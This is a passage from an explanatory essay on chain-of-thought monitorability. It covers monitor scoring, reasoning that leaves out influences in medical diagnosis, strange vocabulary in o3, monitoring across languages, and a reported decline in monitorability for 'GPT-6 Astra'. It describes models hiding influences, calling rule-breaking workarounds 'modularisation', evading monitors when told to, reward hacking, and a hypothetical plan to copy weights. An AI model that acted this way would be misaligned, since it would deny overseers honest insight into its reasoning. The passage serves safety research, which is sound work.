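TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the property that are flagged by the monitor. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of cases without it that are cleared. A monitor that flags everything scores $1 \times 0 = 0$, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

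In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Results were poor on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect that a model is trying to please the user.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two large runs of reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose early and then changed little, which is some evidence against the fear that rewarding only correct answers will quickly make the reasoning unreadable. But two runs are a small sample, and much longer training might still make it unreadable.

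OpenAI also trained a series of models whose initial training computation varied by a factor of more than a hundred, then compared models of equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model also cost more to run, and OpenAI calls this extra cost a "monitorability tax". This result fits the depth argument, since a larger model can do more computation between one written word and the next. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

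Monitors also improved when experimenters asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint. Most of the gain came from the new reasoning the model wrote before replying, and the reply alone helped less. Anthropic saw something similar inside Claude, where the pattern for "adjective" became prominent only once someone asked about parts of speech. A model may leave some things out of its chain of thought because the task didn't call for them.

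A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can score well even if the reasoning didn't help. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a small test in which a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint from an authority had changed, but a rule that used only the final answer did just as well. Comparing the monitor with one without access to the reasoning is therefore more informative than looking at its score alone.

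### What a model leaves out

Even when a model needs its chain of thought, it may not write down everything that affects the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a hard medical-diagnosis task and looked at correct answers that the models could not have reached without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of these answers and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24 per cent, but the models almost never mentioned either influence in their reasoning.

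Vocabulary can't explain this, since every language has words for a patient's sex. A more likely explanation is that the hidden states behind each written word also encode who the patient is, and can influence the next word without the model mentioning it. The text then contains the steps of the diagnosis but not why the model preferred one step to another.

This weakens the case for monitoring bias more than it weakens the case for monitoring plans. A single fact about a patient can affect an answer in one pass through the layers. A plan to copy a model's weights and hide the traces has many steps that depend on one another, and a model would have to write at least some of them down.

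Training can also reduce how much of its reasoning a model writes down. A penalty for long reasoning encourages it to skip steps, and a reward for reasoning that looks good encourages it to write only what graders like. Korbak and colleagues point out that even rewards for good-looking final answers may affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds the case of rewards that measure something other than what the developers wanted. It also cites work on accidents in which graders are shown the reasoning.

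Publishing the reasoning could add to these pressures, since companies would want it to look respectable. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says this was the main reason the company hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, and that a secondary reason was to prevent competitors from training on it. Hiding the reasoning protects it from one source of distortion, but leaves outsiders dependent on OpenAI for almost everything they know about it.

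### Familiar words in unfamiliar senses

OpenAI's model o3 uses words such as "vantage", "illusions", "overshadow" and "disclaim" in its reasoning where they make little sense, sometimes many times in a row. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that, on ordinary science puzzles, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do.

A few of these words are easy to interpret. "Watchers", for instance, seems to mean people who might read the reasoning. Familiar words with changed meanings may be worse for a monitor than gibberish, because they give a reader no cue to ask what they mean. Gemma's use of "lack" for a terse style of answer would have misled people in the same way.

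1a3orn sets out six possible causes, which could all operate at once.

| Possible cause | How the words would arise | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | They express something useful more compactly | Removing them does serious harm to performance |
| Accident | Training strengthened them because they happened to occur in successful attempts | Removing them does little or no harm |
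| A mental break | Filler pushes a repetitive line of thought further into the past | They come in long runs, and removing them does some harm |
| Concealment | They hide the reasoning from people | They are more common when people are likely to be checking |
| Random drift | Nothing in training holds the wording in place | Penalising them costs nothing |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere with each other | They appear mostly on unusual questions |

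Accident is a plausible explanation, because when an attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning makes everything in it a little more likely, including any mistakes. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the red socks from a winning match. In a comment on the post, the researcher Bronson Schoen quotes Meta's report on one of its coding models, where the company writes that gibberish usually becomes rarer early in training but can increase later, once some attempts containing it have succeeded.

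The word counts are evidence against concealment. On puzzles about AI alignment, where a model might well expect people to be checking, o3 used "marinade" 6,943 times as often as people do, a lower ratio than on the science puzzles. This is only one word, but concealment would predict a higher ratio on the alignment puzzles. 1a3orn understands that making models keep to human language lowers their performance somewhat, which is also evidence against random drift. DeepSeek reported slightly lower coding scores when it rewarded its model for keeping to one language, which is consistent with this.

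The obvious experiment is to delete the odd words and measure how much worse the model does. Another commenter, Jozdien, who has studied illegible reasoning, expects a small loss. On this view the words have no meaning, but each one gives the model another pass through its layers, as rows of dots did for the small models that Pfau and colleagues trained. Jozdien also points out that the result would be hard to interpret, because deleting the model's usual words puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which could by itself lower its scores.

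Others are more confident that a new language is forming. Languagehat's *On Thinkish* quotes the writer Nicholas Andresen, who compares the odd vocabulary to Llanito, the mixture of Spanish and English spoken in Gibraltar. Llanito speakers use whichever word fits best from either language, which puzzles outsiders. A reader of the blog remembered a four-year-old in northern Spain who asked for *pan con butter* because "butter" is shorter than *mantequilla*. QwQ's use of the English word "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence looks similar. The comparison is weaker for o3's "marinade", because nobody has shown that the word has any particular meaning in o3's reasoning, whereas the child used "butter" in its usual sense.

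Andresen expects the drift to continue because a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not people can follow the reasoning. This argument leaves out what developers can do to counter the drift, as DeepSeek's language reward shows. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* says that drift is unlikely and that newer models write like this less, or not at all. A reply questions whether that is true of OpenAI's models, since the company has published few examples of their recent reasoning. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that models already use words in idiosyncratic ways but that it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

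One way to find out what a word in a model's reasoning means is to study what the model does with it. *What can Wittgenstein teach us about LLM safety research* borrows Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in its use, and asks whether a model can paraphrase its own reasoning and work with the paraphrase. Hewitt and colleagues' test for new tokens would suit this purpose. If o3 reached the same answers with "people reading this" in place of "watchers", the paraphrase would be a good one. If no paraphrase of "marinade" worked but deleting the word made no difference, there would be little reason to think it meant anything.

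### Reasoning in a language the reader doesn't know

The text may also be ordinary Russian, and the shop's auditor may read only English. If the translation uses "blue" for both *siniy* and *goluboy*, it will lose a distinction that the model reported, and the extra charge for Thursday's delivery will look like a mistake to the auditor.

Qi and colleagues had this problem in mind when they made models reason in the user's language, which somewhat reduced their accuracy. A company that monitors with a multilingual model has more freedom in choosing the reasoning language, but it still needs to know whether the monitor works as well in Swahili as in English.

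*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a legibility score of zero to any reasoning that isn't in the language of the prompt, on the grounds that a monitor should flag an unexpected switch. A model that answers a Chinese question after reasoning in clear English therefore gets zero, even if everyone on the monitoring team reads English. The paper accepts that the rule may be wrong for translation tasks, or for models that reason mainly in one language, and suggests that later versions could allow any widely used language.

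The largest cross-language test so far is by Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, in *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, C. The simple hint pointed to C directly. The complex hint required the model to number the options from 0 to 3 and compute $(K+Q) \bmod 4$, without specifying $K$ or $Q$. When a model chose C, the researchers checked whether its reasoning was honest about the hint's influence. They judged that 95.9 per cent of these cases failed the check, and the failures were worst in languages with little training data.

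That figure overstates the problem for monitoring. In one example, Qwen3-32B worked out the right answer, wrote that it should now apply the encoding instruction, made up values for $K$ and $Q$, and arrived at C. Onyame and colleagues count this as deceptive because the model invented the values to fit. But anyone who reads the reasoning can see that the hint changed the answer, which is all OpenAI's definition of monitorability requires. Invented procedures like this account for 67 per cent of the failures.

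In a more troubling example, GPT-OSS-120B rejected the hint as nonsense in its reasoning and settled on the right answer, but then gave C as its final answer. A monitor would have needed to compare the reasoning with the final answer to catch this.

The study is also weak evidence about the effect of language, because most combinations of model and language came close to the maximum rate, which leaves little room for languages to differ. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it, in several languages, to see whether the answers changed. How much the models relied on their reasoning varied with the language. A reassuring chain of thought is weaker evidence in a language where the model relies less on its written reasoning.

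A better test would score a monitor twice on the same reasoning, once in the original language and once in a careful English translation. If the translation raised the score, the monitor had trouble reading the original and needs to be improved. If both scores were lower than the monitor's score on the model's English reasoning for the same tasks, the original reasoning contained less of the relevant information, and the model needs to change.

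### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI found Astra less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that varied what the monitor could see. Astra was less monitorable at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read only the chain of thought, and also when it saw everything. Astra was more monitorable than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and final answers.

Most of the decline came from Astra's chains of thought being shorter and more often empty. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length from the two models, the gap largely closed on three of the tests but remained on two others. One of those two uses health questions that include a patient's opinion. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Oddly, Astra's final answers on this test acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the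 reasoning missed those acknowledgments.

Wording made a difference too. Some of the coding tasks cannot be completed without breaking a rule. Sol's reasoning tended to describe this as bypassing the constraint, while Astra's often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary modularisation (dividing a program into parts). OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not clear evidence of deliberate obfuscation. A monitor that accepts Astra's description could miss the broken rule, much as Whorf's workers missed the danger of the "empty" drums.

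*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sorts such failures by treating monitoring as a sequence of five conditions and looking for the earliest one that isn't met. Astra's empty chains of thought fail the condition that reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks. Its health answers fail a later condition, that the text must reflect the model's computation. Longer reasoning might fix the first failure but would not obviously fix the second.

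OpenAI also measures how well a model follows instructions about the style of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is good for monitoring, because a model that can't control its reasoning is less likely to be able to disguise it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* called this inability reassuring. Scores have since risen. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. OpenAI is still investigating why, but has found that the increase correlates with Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. When told to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded, though apparently not on tasks that required written reasoning.

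These results don't show that Astra behaves worse. In the replayed coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for Sol, but a model that is harder to monitor might get fewer flags for that reason alone. The decline matters even to a company that trusts its model, because OpenAI relies on monitoring partly to find out whether its training has worked.

Pachocki gives three reasons for the trend. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and companies have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to keep the private reasoning separate. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they can do much more without writing anything. None of these reasons depends on human language being too limited to express what a model thinks.

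OpenAI says that if later models show similar declines, it would soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds another way to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### Partial evidence

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. The findings on medical diagnosis support this view. A doctor might read the chain of thought to learn why a model suggested a disease, but it may omit a reason that affected the suggestion.

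Korbak and colleagues reply that a monitor's job is easier, because it only has to detect trouble more often than it would without the written reasoning. They add that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the company can easily have the model try again. They also warn that a chain of thought that shows no trouble is not strong evidence of safety when the model didn't need to write out its reasoning.

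An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model cheats on one task in 1,000, and a monitor flags 80 per cent of the cheating and 1 per cent of the honest work. The probability that a flagged task involves cheating is then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 7.4\%,$$

or 74 times the original rate. For a task with no flag, the probability falls to about 1 in 4,900. Now suppose the next model writes less, and the monitor catches only 40 per cent of its cheating. A flag still means a probability of 3.8 per cent, but the absence of one means about 1 in 1,650, not much better than knowing nothing. As models write less, a flag remains a good reason to investigate, while a clean reading loses most of its value.

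Barez and colleagues also recommend, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, keeping written reasoning for communication and checking it against the model's internals. Pachocki likewise hopes to combine it with monitors that have direct access to a network's hidden states. The disagreement is mainly about how far people can rely on the text until such methods work.

There are signs that monitors could recover some of a model's reasoning from its hidden states. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* describes a case involving software security flaws in which simple classifiers called probes recovered the content of key reasoning steps from a model's hidden states. Editing those states along one of the directions the researchers had found changed what the model wrote, so the model was using this information.

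*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* compares probes with a monitor based on GPT-5.2 that read the text. The probes often did better than the monitor on data unlike the training examples, and so did a method that only counts how often each word occurs. The chain of thought evidently contained clues that the monitor missed, as one would expect if some words had drifted from their usual meaning. But these tasks were chosen because reading does badly on them. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, which introduces five such tasks, says that reading the text is often enough for simple detection tasks and is still one of the best methods for catching misbehaviour.

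Probes can also miss things, because someone has to decide in advance what they should detect. Methods that translate hidden states into English are more open-ended, but they can add details that weren't in those states. Written reasoning can reveal something nobody thought to look for, as "Let's hack" did.

Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results and use them when deciding whether to train or release a model, for example by going back to an earlier version if monitorability drops during training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar recommendation in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Korbak and colleagues do not ask companies to protect the chain of thought in all circumstances, since training a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer.

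Suppose the paint shop's model writes that both samples are blue but charges the Thursday price for one of them. An auditor who reads this reasoning could also use a probe trained on the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy*, and find that the model's hidden states put the samples on different sides of it. This would give the auditor an explanation for the bill that the written reasoning did not contain, but only if someone had thought to train a probe for shades of blue.
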